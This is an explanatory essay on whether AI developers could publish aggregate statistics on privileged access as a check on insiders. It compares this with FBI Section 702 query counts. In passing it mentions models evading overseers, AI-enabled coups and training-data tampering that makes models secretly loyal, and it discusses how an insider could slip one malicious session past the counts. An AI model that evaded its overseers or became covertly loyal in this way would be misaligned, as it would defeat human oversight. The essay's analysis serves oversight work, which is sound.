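# Publishing statistics on privileged access at AI developers: can the public be the last check on insiders?

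## Privileged access at AI developers and the problem of who checks the checkers

In computing, privileged access is permission to do things that ordinary staff accounts cannot. At a company developing large AI models, it includes permission to copy the model weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model), use versions the public never gets, change safety settings, and edit the logs that record who did what. An insider is anyone whose job gives them access that outsiders lack, from an engineer to the chief executive. Insiders with privileged access could do the most damage.

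Outsiders see little of the privileged access at AI developers. Much of it concerns internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own models, whether or not the public can use them too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and that companies publish very little about who may use such models or on what terms.

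One proposed check on insiders is to publish aggregate statistics, meaning totals or rates that don't name people or describe individual events. A developer might report how many people can copy its model weights, how often someone used an emergency procedure to bypass normal approvals, and how often someone overrode a safeguard.

### Why developers need these powers

Some jobs require privileged access. A hotel's head housekeeper, for example, has a card that opens every room so that they can all be cleaned, while a guest's card opens only one. At an AI developer, someone has to move a model's weights from the machines that train it to the machines that serve customers, and someone has to grant and withdraw everyone else's permissions.

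Break-glass access is emergency access that skips the normal approval but is logged and reviewed afterwards. The name comes from emergency keys kept behind glass, where a broken pane shows that someone took the key. Companies need this kind of access for cases such as a service failing at night while the only person who can approve access is asleep.

An override is a decision by an authorised person to set aside a safeguard, a refusal or a review result. If a shop's till rejects a refund because the receipt is missing, a manager who remembers the customer can approve it anyway. AI safeguards make similar mistakes. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses, for example, will also block the company's own biosecurity testers.

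A helpful-only model lacks the refusals trained into the public version. If someone asks how to get into a neighbour's email account, the public version should decline, but the helpful-only version answers. Stix and colleagues describe experiments with such models as ordinary industry practice. Testers need them to find out how much harm a model could do, because refusals would hide what it is capable of.

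An insider with other aims could also use all of these powers. In Stix and colleagues' examples, a rogue employee uses an internal model for private ends, or tampers with the next model's training data so that it and its successors are secretly loyal to that employee. The danger is greater with senior insiders. Access may extend to the whole company, to chosen teams or to a handful of leaders, in the extreme case only the chief executive, and Stix and colleagues expect little or no meaningful oversight where only leaders have it. A leader with a very capable unrestricted model would need fewer willing subordinates to gain power over competitors or even a state, a scenario that the research organisation Forethought worked out in its report on AI-enabled coups. What people with such access might do is also among the biggest worries in Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments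 have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. These scenarios are hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues concede that some of their picture is speculative because companies disclose so little.

### The chain of checks

Suppose an engineer uses break-glass access on a Sunday night to copy an unreleased model's weights to another server. Who would find out whether he was repairing a fault or stealing them?

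When an insider uses privileged access to a file, the log should record his name, the time and the file. But a log records only what its configuration covers, and the administrator who writes the configuration can narrow it temporarily or delete the entry later. An append-only log, which accepts new entries but exposes any removal or alteration of old ones, would reveal the deletion but not an event that the system never recorded. More automation does not solve the problem either. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers software that tests controls around the clock, and warns of an "infinite regress" because the audit software also needs oversight.

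The next check is the security team, which reads the alerts and asks the engineer to explain what he did. Its members need wide permissions to investigate, and their chief reports to the executives. If a vice-president ordered the engineer to make the copy, the team must take its finding to the vice-president's colleagues.

Companies in other industries handle this situation with internal audit, a team that evaluates the company's controls and reports to the board of directors instead of to senior management. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the usual division of labour, known as the Three Lines Model. The teams that make the product own its risks, specialists such as compliance and security staff support and challenge them, and internal audit assesses the work of both. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the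 head of audit tells it how far to trust the chief risk officer. Gomez and colleagues include privileged access in internal audit's remit. Their auditors would test whether access controls on unreleased models hold and whether the logs capture the relevant events, and would examine who may override a decision to hold back a release.

Based on public information, Schuett found no leading AI developer with an internal audit function. OpenAI has since started building one. Two undated OpenAI job adverts, *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader* and *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, describe a team that is building internal audit "from the ground up", with technology and cybersecurity among its subjects. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds some regulatory pressure. As Gomez and colleagues read it, the code requires signatories to make the board or an equivalent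 body responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risk, but doesn't specify who does the checking.

Internal audit has its own weaknesses. Schuett notes that senior managers find informal ways to influence it. Gomez and colleagues add that outsiders may dismiss in-house audits as "marking one's own homework", and that auditors who come from the technical teams may examine controls they recently helped to build. Companies typically audit even high-risk areas once a year, so the Sunday copy could go unexamined for months.

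Management can also abolish an internal check by reorganising the company. OpenAI split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, this was the third safety structure the company had taken apart. The Preparedness team was not an audit function, and a team that answers to the board should be harder to dissolve if the board is willing to defend it.

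Boards are not well placed to do so. Their non-executive members work part-time and depend on what the executives choose to pass on, a gap that internal audit should fill. Schuett gives the example of OpenAI's board in 2023. Some directors reportedly felt that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had withheld information from them and even lied. They dismissed him, but had to leave themselves after criticism inside the company and a public outcry. Schuett warns that many details remain private, and that nobody can say whether an audit function would have changed the outcome.

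The board therefore needs external assurance, which is a check of the company's figures or controls by an outside party that can see the underlying records. In practice, the outside party often can't see all of those records. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions and did not inspect the most sensitive evidence. Even an evaluator who works inside the company depends on it for access.

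Financial ties also complicate auditing. Some audit firms sell consultancy to the companies they audit. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), Miles Brundage, the former policy chief, expects demand for independent audits to come from business customers and from insurers, who could refuse cover without one. One specialised AI insurer has already donated to his institute, AVERI. The donation gives an advocate of audits a financial tie to a firm that may come to depend on them, though it is no scandal.

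In principle, a regulator can compel disclosures that an auditor can only request, but someone should check the regulator's work too. California's SB 53, which in July 2026 was the only state law on frontier AI safety in force, requires the largest developers to report on the risks of their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. According to Transformer, the reports go to the governor's emergency office, where one science adviser reviews them, and the law sets no minimum for their contents. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but companies fought it, and the requirement was dropped in negotiations. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which follows these laws, told Transformer that "There's no way to know from the outside" what is in them. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but only of whether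 a company follows its own safety plan.

Each link in the chain so far is a small group of people, whom an insider with enough standing can dismiss, mislead, befriend or pay. Nobody can do that to the public as a whole. The argument for making the public the last link is that journalists, customers, rival companies and voters have no common superior whom an insider could pressure. But they can see very little. A developer cannot publish its logs, and Gomez and colleagues caution that even documents describing how the controls work would help attackers get round them. The developer can safely publish only totals, which are compiled from the logs and pass through every other link before they reach the public.

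### Staff, administrators, executives

How far a published total binds an insider probably depends on what that insider controls.

Suppose a researcher uses a helpful-only model to write malicious software for a friend. She cannot alter the log or the count, so the published figures include her misuse. But they do not name her, and she has more to fear from the security team than from any reader. If publication restrains her, it does so by giving her employer a reason to reduce an embarrassing number.

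Administrators who control the logs can keep an event out of the published count. The public cannot detect the omission unless there is a second record that those administrators cannot alter.

Executives control the administrators and seldom need to falsify anything, because they can authorise their own use of privileged access, decide what counts as an override, or stop publishing. But they also put their names to the published figure, so any employee who knows it is false has information that could be used against them. Schuett suggests that internal audit could give such employees a protected place to report it.

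Stix and colleagues mention that companies may also give AI systems access to code, computing power and other models. A statistic on how many people hold privileged access would not count these systems.

### Deep and shallow secrets

Legal scholarship on government secrecy best explains what publishing a total achieves when every individual event stays secret. In 1988 the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished shallow secrets from deep ones in private dealings. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work, but not what anyone said there, the secret is shallow. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, it is deep. She can respond to a shallow secret by asking about the meeting, complaining or looking for another job, but she can do nothing about a deep one.

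Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, applied the distinction to state secrets and treated it as a matter of degree. In his account, a secret's depth depends on how many people know that something is hidden, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it.

The Sunday copy is a deep secret. No journalist will ask about it because none has reason to suspect it. If the developer reports using break-glass access eleven times in a quarter, readers still do not know who copied what, but all eleven events become shallow secrets. People can ask why there were eleven when the previous quarter had two, and whether anyone reviewed them. Pozen recommends rules of this type for governments, which he calls second-order disclosure. Officials reveal what kinds of act they have taken, why and on what legal authority, but not the particulars. For deep secrets, he rates such rules above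 freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits, both of which require people to know roughly what they are looking for.

He acknowledges the limits. Nobody can specify in advance every fact that will turn out to matter. If a developer reports its break-glass uses but not its changes to the logging system, the changes remain as deep a secret as before, perhaps deeper if readers assume the report is complete. An official may also ignore a duty to report, and outsiders might never learn of it, although the duty makes concealment riskier because the official is then breaking the law. Even a shallow secret can hide misconduct, and the legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon draws attention to those that conceal illegal acts by governments.

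Two of Pozen's points weaken the case for relying on the public in particular. First, he argues that the diversity of the people who know a secret matters more than their number. For example, telling a few Justice Department lawyers about a CIA assassination plot may stop it, because their job is to enforce the law. By that reasoning, an auditor or regulator who sees the details of the Sunday copy is a better check than a million readers who see only a total. Second, he argues that the public has a claim to know because a government acts in its citizens' name and with their taxes. A private company does neither, so the case for publishing a developer's figures has to rest on the harm that its insiders could do to people outside the company.

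Public bodies and companies have published enough totals, or similar records, to test whether publication restrains insiders. Three questions apply to these records. The first is whether publication changed what insiders did. A falling count does not settle this, because the insiders may have changed how they count. The second is what secrecy removed, since some omissions protect a person or a legitimate operation and others protect the insiders from scrutiny. The third is whether anyone outside could check the number. The hardest thing to check is completeness, meaning that the count includes every event it claims to cover. If a report counts eleven events, an outsider with access to the records can confirm that each one happened, but has nothing to inspect for a twelfth that nobody logged.

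## Proposals for AI developers to publish access statistics

Several groups of researchers want AI developers to disclose who uses their internal models, but they disagree about how much the public should see. The broadest proposal is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), where Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, among other measures against a seizure of power, disclosing who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power. They consider this most important where the stakes are highest, as in military use and AI research.

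The statistics should include compute because a headcount alone can mislead. If two hundred employees may use a model but one director's projects take up half the machines that run it, access is narrower in practice than the headcount suggests. Forethought warns against letting a small group of executives have much stronger AI research capabilities than everyone else, whether through better models or more compute.

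### Full figures for some, redacted figures for everyone else

Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI developers would ideally publish everything to prevent coups. They accept that some details could endanger national security, help people misuse the systems or give away intellectual property. They say developers should still share those details with several trusted groups, including government officials, legislators from all major parties, independent auditors and a significant number of their own employees, and give the public a redacted version.

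Auditors would need enough access to check that the information is accurate and that each redaction is appropriate. A redaction can protect the company as easily as it protects the public. If a developer cited security to redact the line on executives' use of a helpful-only model, only someone who had read the line could judge whether security was the real reason.

An executive who wanted to misuse a model could try to abolish the reporting first. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but gives several reasons to install them anyway. Ending a transparency measure deprives other powerful people of information, and they can resist. A legislator who has received figures every quarter will notice when they stop. Safeguards that take little of researchers' time are also harder to abolish on the grounds that they reduce productivity.

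Another reason is that many people who would seize power if they had an easy chance would never go to the trouble of creating one. A chief executive who has to dismantle a review process before he can use an unrestricted model alone must decide to do something wrong and then begin doing it in front of colleagues. Forethought thinks that closing off easy openings might prevent most coup attempts, even where a determined person could force a way through. "Most" is a guess, since there is no record of such attempts to count. The same reasoning applies to smaller abuses. A curious engineer may leave a break-glass account alone if he knows that someone reviews every session, while a paid spy will use it regardless. Here the deterrent is the review, and publishing a figure helps by making it harder for the company to let reviews lapse quietly.

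Forethought's last reason is that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so everyone, including today's leaders, has an interest in rules against it. People who can see that they will have exclusive access have less interest in such rules, which is a good argument for agreeing on them early.

Stix and colleagues propose more limited public disclosure. Each company would write an internal usage policy that sets out which employees and AI systems may use which internal models, and on what conditions. A security research team with clearance might have full access and the sales team little or none, and permissions would narrow as models became more capable. The company would share this policy with the staff who hold access and possibly with a government agency. The public would get only high-level information, such as which test results trigger restrictions and who sits on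 the board that oversees internal use.

One of their reasons is that detailed disclosure could speed up the race between companies. This argument is stronger against some figures than others. A company that learns how much compute a rival has moved into internal research has a reason to do the same, but it has no comparable reason to react if it learns that forty people at the rival can copy the weights.

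### Headcounts, seniority and a 90-day rhythm

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific list. It covers any model that does privileged tasks, meaning work that shapes the developer's own research, development or infrastructure, such as writing training code or evaluating other models. Stix and colleagues count a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. Under that narrower definition, a model would drop out of the statistics on the day of its public release, even if the same engineers kept using it with the same permissions.

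Their list covers capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Under governance, they want developers to state who has access to internally deployed models, including the approximate number of employees, their seniority and any tiers of permission. This would help outsiders assess the risk from insiders and how concentrated control over powerful systems has become.

Those two concerns conflict, because letting more people copy the weights gives a thief more people to bribe or impersonate, while letting fewer do so leaves control with a smaller group. A single figure for "people with access" would therefore be hard to interpret, since either a rise or a fall could be an improvement. Developers could avoid this by counting each permission separately. Few people need to be able to copy or alter the weights, but many more could use the model through a system that logs what they do.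 This arrangement would also partly reconcile Forethought's wish for wide access with the tight tiers that Stix and colleagues prefer.

Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer significantly changes how it uses its internal models. Such models can change continuously through further training, so they have no natural release date. Developers could instead add a section to system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. That would be more convenient, but it could miss uses unrelated to the model being released, and it would depend on companies continuing to publish the cards. A fixed schedule is also easier to enforce.

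Combining a fixed schedule with early reports makes counts of events harder to compare between periods. If a significant change cuts a reporting period to 45 days, the number of break-glass sessions will roughly halve for that reason alone. A developer would have to state the length of each period, or keep reporting event counts quarterly even when it reported other information early.

Charnock and colleagues concede several risks besides the risk that details of safeguards would help attackers. Companies may fear for their reputations if disclosure reveals poor internal processes. Developers could also point to competitors with weaker governance to justify not improving their own. The most awkward risk for access statistics, which they take from METR, is that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. Many of the relevant numbers come from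 the company's own reviews, so a company that reviews itself less will report fewer problems. They propose that outside reviewers keep unfavourable findings confidential, which may make companies more open with the reviewers but would keep those findings from the public.

They also acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify a report without access to the internal models and infrastructure. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because California requires companies to publish safety frameworks, which others can later compare with the companies' conduct. Others could detect a false figure this way only if the truth came out by some other means, such as a leak or an inspection. As an example of stronger oversight, Charnock and colleagues cite an inspection in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

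Access numbers are not among the four disclosures that Charnock and colleagues would put first. Those four were chosen to bring significant benefits at little cost or risk to companies:

- which worrying model behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond;
- how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
- what safety mitigations cover internal models;
- what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what method.

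Only the last calls for a number, and they suggest that even this number may belong in private summaries to regulators. They do not explain why they left out access numbers, but they treat details of which employees can use internal models as sensitive and recommend high-level summaries for the public.

Companies sometimes publish internal figures voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff who used its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic also described the model as "widely used internally", which does not specify how many people used it.

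### Who chooses what to count

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers publish reports like those social media companies have published for more than a decade. It derives six design principles from the social media reports, which already followed three of them reasonably well. The reports gathered the information in one place, organised it around set questions and, in the best cases, gave readers the context to understand it.

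The other three requirements are that someone independent of the company specifies what goes into the report, every company uses the same format, and each statistic comes with its method of calculation. Social media companies generally failed to meet these. They chose their own metrics, which let them report mainly on what made them look good, and they rarely gave outsiders enough access to check the results.

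Statistics on break-glass (emergency) access would be easy to distort in the same way. If an engineer logs in six times in one night to repair a failed server, one developer might count six sessions and another a single emergency. Both counts would be accurate, but a reader comparing them would wrongly conclude that the first developer had used emergency access more.

The EU's Digital Services Act specifies what large platforms must report, including the number of content moderators by language, rather than leaving the choice to the companies. In its first report under the act, X listed more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English, and at most two for each of several other languages, including Dutch, Italian and Polish. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, X had meanwhile stopped updating its voluntary transparency pages. Even a simple headcount by category revealed a disparity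 that the company had little reason to publicize. A count of the people who can copy model weights, broken down by seniority, would be a similar statistic.

The same research group scores developers each year on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) assessed 13 companies against 100 indicators and found that the average score had fallen from 58 in the previous edition to about 40. The indicators and the mix of companies had changed, so the two averages are not strictly comparable, but most companies that appeared in both editions also scored lower, with Meta losing 29 points and OpenAI 14.

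None of the 100 indicators covers how many people have privileged access, how break-glass procedures are used or how often overrides occur. The closest ones cover measures against model theft, oversight mechanisms and whistleblower protection. The indicator called "users of internal products and services" refers to the monthly users of the developer's own products, not to people with privileged access.

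The omission probably matters, because companies disclose more when asked. For the 2024 edition, the researchers required companies to submit reports, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. An indicator for weight access might lead at least some of them to publish a figure. They could later withdraw it, however, as Wan and colleagues found companies had sometimes done with other information. AI21 Labs, for example, published the compute behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

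### What the law requires, and who receives it

Rules in California, New York and the European Union now touch on internal use, but none requires developers to publish figures on privileged access.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades its overseers. They must also regularly send summaries of their risk assessments to the governor's emergency office, but these are not made public. Because the framework describes procedures, a developer can comply without disclosing how many people use its internal models.

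The internal-use summaries may not be shared widely within the government either. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the attorney general or the emergency office may pass reports of critical safety incidents and reports from employees to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but that provision does not list the summaries. The emergency office must also report to the legislature every year from 1 January 2027, but the State of California's listing for that report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, covers only critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed.

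New York's RAISE Act will create a similar arrangement when it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, 2026). Charnock and colleagues read the act as requiring confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the act also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services to run its reporting channels. The public framework must have the same contents as California's.

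The EU's code of practice binds only the companies that sign it. Signatories must send model reports to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. The reports must describe how the company has used a model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal deployments a company should disclose or make public.

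Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure. It argues that private disclosure alone cannot create the trust that public disclosure does.

Neither these three sets of rules nor the proposals from Forethought, Stix and colleagues, and Charnock and colleagues call for developers to report the number of break-glass sessions or overrides to the public or a regulator. A developer could still report these numbers voluntarily.

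### A specimen report

The table below shows what a quarterly report on privileged access might look like. The developer and all the figures are invented.

| Invented figures | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| People able to copy the weights of unreleased models, on the last day of the quarter | 38 | 41 |
| Break-glass sessions | 58 | 63 |
| Sessions that someone reviewed within seven days | 55 (95%) | 57 (90%) |
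| Overrides by engineers | 102 | 96 |
| Overrides by managers | 19 | 21 |
| Overrides by executives | 0 | 3 |
| Sessions that reviewers judged unjustified | 1 | 2 |
| Sessions from the previous quarter that still had no review | 0 | 0 |

Regularly publishing the number of people with access to model weights would show readers the size of the group and whether it is growing. The number would be more useful if the developer also reported how many people had gained and lost access. If the count rose from 38 to 41, for example, nine gains and six losses would account for the change. If the figures did not add up, any reader could ask why. Consistent figures can still be false, but a company hiding one person would have to continue the deception in every later report.

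A spy who sees a published total of 41 learns how many people are worth approaching, but not their names. He may already have a rough list from job titles on professional networking sites. A breakdown by office would help him much more, because an entry showing two people in a small branch would nearly identify them. Rounding the total to "about 40" would keep very little from him, and readers would lose little besides the ability to check the sums.

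Staff at this developer used the emergency "break-glass" procedure 63 times in thirteen weeks, or almost five times a week. A reader may reasonably suspect that it has become a substitute for a slow approval process, and a board member could ask management to fix the approvals. Someone with stolen credentials would learn from the same figure that emergency sessions are routine and that one more is unlikely to surprise anybody.

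**Prompt review.** The share of sessions reviewed within a week fell from 95 to 90 per cent, which means that six reviews were late, up from three. Numbers that small can vary that much by chance, so only a much steeper fall, or one that lasted several quarters, would show that the reviewers were falling behind. Of all the lines, this one probably helps a thief most, because he can estimate from it that he has about a one in ten chance of going unexamined for at least a week.

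**Overrides by rank.** The totals hardly changed, from 121 to 120, so without the breakdown nobody would notice that executives had begun to override safeguards. If executives normally do so about once every two quarters, the chance of three or more overrides in a single quarter is only about 1.4 per cent, so readers have good grounds to ask what happened. The breakdown also exposes individuals, because if only two executives hold this power, most employees will know who they are. That is arguably a benefit, since the other lines do little to restrain executives. A spy also learns from the breakdown that an executive's account can switch off a safeguard and is therefore worth stealing.

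The number of unjustified sessions is easy to misread. If two developers each have five in a quarter, and thorough reviewers at one catch four while hurried reviewers at the other catch one, the more careful company publishes the worse figure. This could discourage self-scrutiny, as Charnock and colleagues worry, and readers who reward low numbers would make the problem worse. A thief who reads the figure learns that reviewers sometimes reject a session, but not how many bad ones they miss, which he would need to know to estimate his own chances.

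### One malicious session among sixty

The proposed statistics would not reveal the engineer in the earlier example, who may have stolen a model's weights on a Sunday night, if his session looked like the others.

If ordinary faults lead to an average of 60 break-glass sessions a quarter and occur independently of one another, the count will follow a Poisson distribution. Its typical variation is the square root of the average, which here is about 8. Most quarters will have between 52 and 68 sessions, and about 95 per cent will have between 45 and 75, so the one session added by the theft is well within the variation expected by chance.

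A count of 61 sessions should arouse little suspicion. It could mean 61 ordinary sessions, or 60 ordinary sessions and one malicious one. Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 60, 60 ordinary sessions are 61/60 times as likely as 61, so the count raises the odds that there was a malicious session by less than 2 per cent. Even a count of 76, which chance alone would reach or exceed in about one quarter in forty, multiplies those odds by only 76/60, an increase of 27 per cent. Readers should take a count of 76 as a sign of more faults or laxer approvals, but only as weak evidence of a single theft.

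Persistent abuse is not much easier to detect. An insider who misused the procedure once a week would add 13 sessions a quarter, raising the expected total to 73. Without any abuse, the count would be that high by chance in about one quarter in eighteen. If he misused it only once a quarter, a reader would have to average about 240 quarters of counts, or sixty years, to reduce the typical variation in the average to half a session, so that the extra session stood out clearly. The reader would also need a reliable average from before the abuse started, and if a spy had been there from the beginning, his sessions would already be included in it.

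Real counts would probably be noisier than this, because emergencies come in clusters. If the 60 sessions came from 20 outages that each needed three, the typical variation would be three times the square root of 20, or about 13. A total can still reveal a large change in practice. If the count doubled to 120 and stayed there, chance could not plausibly explain it.

The last line of the specimen works differently because it should always be zero. It counts sessions from the previous quarter that still had no review. Reviewers have had at least a full quarter to look at each one, so there should be no normal backlog that could hide a misused session. Suppose innocent lapses leave one session unreviewed in one quarter out of fifty, and an insider who misuses a session manages to keep it from the reviewers half the time. A count of one is then about 25 times as likely in a quarter with such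 an insider as in a quarter without. If the odds of misuse were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, they are now about 1 to 40.

If nobody reviewed what someone did with emergency access, the explanation is still much more likely to be innocent, but readers can now ask which session it was and why it was missed. The company should be able to answer within a day, and a refusal would itself be informative. If the published count of unreviewed sessions is zero, a thief learns only that reviewers eventually look at every session, and the developer has every reason to let him know that.

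Developers could report similar figures, such as the number of sessions in which the reviewer was also the user, or the number of times someone withdrew emergency credentials from the store without a matching session in the log. The second figure would reveal some of the events missing from the count.

If the engineer copied the weights on the first Sunday in July, the missing review would not appear in these statistics until the report for October to December, about six months later. Publishing it then could lead a company to repair its review process, but would be too late to stop the theft.

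A zero is also the easiest figure to fake. An insider can keep it at zero if he can mark his own session as reviewed or has a friend on the review team. A tired reviewer who approves a batch of sessions without reading them can also keep it there. An outside auditor with access to the logs could re-examine a sample. Ten sessions chosen at random from the 63 in the specimen would have about a 16 per cent chance of including the Sunday copy. Re-examining all 63 would guarantee including it, provided the copy was in the log, and at under five sessions a week that would be a reasonable amount of work.

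## The FBI's published count of searches for Americans' communications

The closest existing model for a published access statistic comes from American surveillance. FBI employees can search intercepted messages for information about Americans. The searches are secret, but since 2022 the government has published the total each year.

The government collects these messages under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress created Section 702 in 2008 to let the government compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners it targets outside the United States. The government does not need a court order for each target, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, made up of eleven federal judges, reviews the general rules once a year. The government may not target Americans, but it collects their messages when they communicate with a target.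 If it targets an arms dealer in Beirut, it also gets his emails to an accountant in Ohio.

If an FBI agent then searches the store for the accountant's email address, he is making a "U.S. person query". The term covers searches for citizens, permanent residents, American companies and some associations. Critics call these backdoor searches, because an agent would need a court order to intercept the accountant's email directly. The law still requires the agent to be looking for foreign intelligence, to have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and to word the search so that it does not bring up more than necessary.

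### What the totals count

The totals appear in the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the thirteenth edition from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. A 2015 law required similar figures from other agencies but exempted the FBI until April 2024. ODNI published the FBI's figures anyway, starting with those for 2021, so the first ones were voluntary, as an AI developer's would be. The FBI had resisted disclosure for years, according to *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article in the online law journal Just Security that argues for requiring a warrant.

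The FBI has counted its searches in two ways. The first method counted every search, so looking up the same email address five times added five to the total. The later method counts each search term once a year, however many employees use it. The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November. The later method's figures for 2021 and 2022 also appear in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered from the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General.

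| Year to November | Counting every search | Counting each term once |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | about 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 |
| 2025 | – | 7,413 |

Both methods cover 2021 and 2022, so readers can separate the real fall in searches from the change in counting. Between those years the total fell by 94 per cent on the old method and 96 per cent on the new one, so the fall was real. The change in method matters more for 2023, when the count was 57,094. That is 71 per cent below the old method's figure of 200,000 for 2022, but only 52 per cent below the new method's figure for that year. More than half of the apparent fall comes from no longer counting repeats. Just Security explains the change but still compares the old figure for 2022 with the latest totals, which gives a fall of 97.5 per cent. On the new method,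 the count fell by 95 per cent from 2022 to 2024 and by 94 per cent from 2022 to 2025.

The year 2021 is also a poor baseline. By the later counting method, searches rose from 852,894 in 2020 to nearly three million in 2021, and most of the increase came from a single investigation into foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure. The 2022 count was 86 per cent below the 2020 count.

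One investigation could move the total that far because the batch tool runs many search terms at once under a single justification. If one term in a batch of fifty relates to an American, the FBI counts all fifty as searches for Americans. It does this partly so that the stricter rules apply to the whole batch, but this inflates the total. ODNI lists 3,486 searches through the batch tool for 2025, equivalent to 47 per cent of that year's total, so a few large batches can still determine whether the figure rises or falls.

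The total counts search terms, not people. Just Security says the later method approximates the number of Americans the FBI searched for, but ODNI warns that one person may account for ten terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses.

Other agencies use different units. The National Security Agency (NSA) counts the terms that its lawyers have approved for searching the contents of messages, whether or not anyone uses them, so its figure is probably slightly too high. For searches of metadata, such as who contacted whom, it counts every search, including repeats. ODNI says it must sometimes revise figures from earlier reports because audits and legal analysis continue after publication. Readers comparing agencies or years therefore have to check the method and the latest edition.

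### What lowered the FBI's number

The steepest fall in searches began in late 2021, before the public had seen any FBI total. Publication could have caused the fall only if the FBI was acting because it expected a total to be published, and other pressures on the bureau were much stronger.

The main pressure came from the surveillance court. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division review FBI searches and report violations to the court, and from about 2016 they found a growing number of improper searches. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's rules, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The FBI responded by requiring staff to give a written reason before they could see the results of a search for an American, but let them pick the reason from a menu.

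The violations continued in 2020 and 2021, when FBI staff improperly searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The donors would have made up about 2 per cent of the total for 2020 or 0.6 per cent for 2021, so no reader could have spotted them in a published figure. The Justice Department's lawyers found such cases by examining individual searches.

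In September 2021 the court also rejected a Justice Department report that the FBI had run no searches for Americans purely to find evidence of a crime in a three-month period. The court wrote that this "strains credulity". The department had previously reported several violations involving such searches, which gave the judges grounds for doubt that a member of the public would not have had.

Until 2021, FBI systems included Section 702 material in every search unless the employee opted out, and some employees searched it without knowing. In June and August 2021, on instructions from the Justice Department's leaders, the FBI changed the default so that staff had to opt in. The court later compared the three months before the change with the three months after it, and called the change the "only apparent explanation" for a steep decline in searches. FBI and Justice Department witnesses told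 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General much the same. Much of the 2021 total therefore resulted from how the software was set up, and the decline does not show that agents became less curious about Americans.

In June 2021 the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for any batch of 100 or more searches, and in September 2023 it extended the rule to batches of any size. Staff ran 62 batches in the year to November 2023 and 13 in the following year, while the published count of searches fell from 57,094 to 5,518.

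In autumn 2021 the FBI replaced the menu of reasons with a text box where staff had to explain each search for an American in their own words. Some staff found ways to read the results without filling it in, so from September 2023 the system required a reason before running the search. The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and to under 1 per cent in the year from April 2024. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thinks the written reasons probably contributed to the fall, because they made staff think and gave auditors a record to review.

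From March 2022, the FBI's deputy director had to approve searches for politicians, journalists and similar figures in advance. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which Congress passed in April 2024, requires a supervisor or a lawyer to approve every search for an American, except where someone's life or safety is at risk. The FBI has so far allowed only lawyers to give this approval.

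Since June 2023, an FBI employee who runs an improper search through negligence loses access until he has retrained. Repeated negligence leads to closer supervision and possibly permanent loss of access. The FBI refers suspected reckless or deliberate misuse to its internal investigators. By November 2024 it had assessed more than 800 cases, found negligence in six and referred one employee for investigation.

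One of the six had labelled a search for an American as a search for a foreigner so he could see the results without giving a reason. The false label also put the search in the wrong column of the statistics. He probably just wanted to avoid the paperwork, and nothing suggests he cared about the published total.

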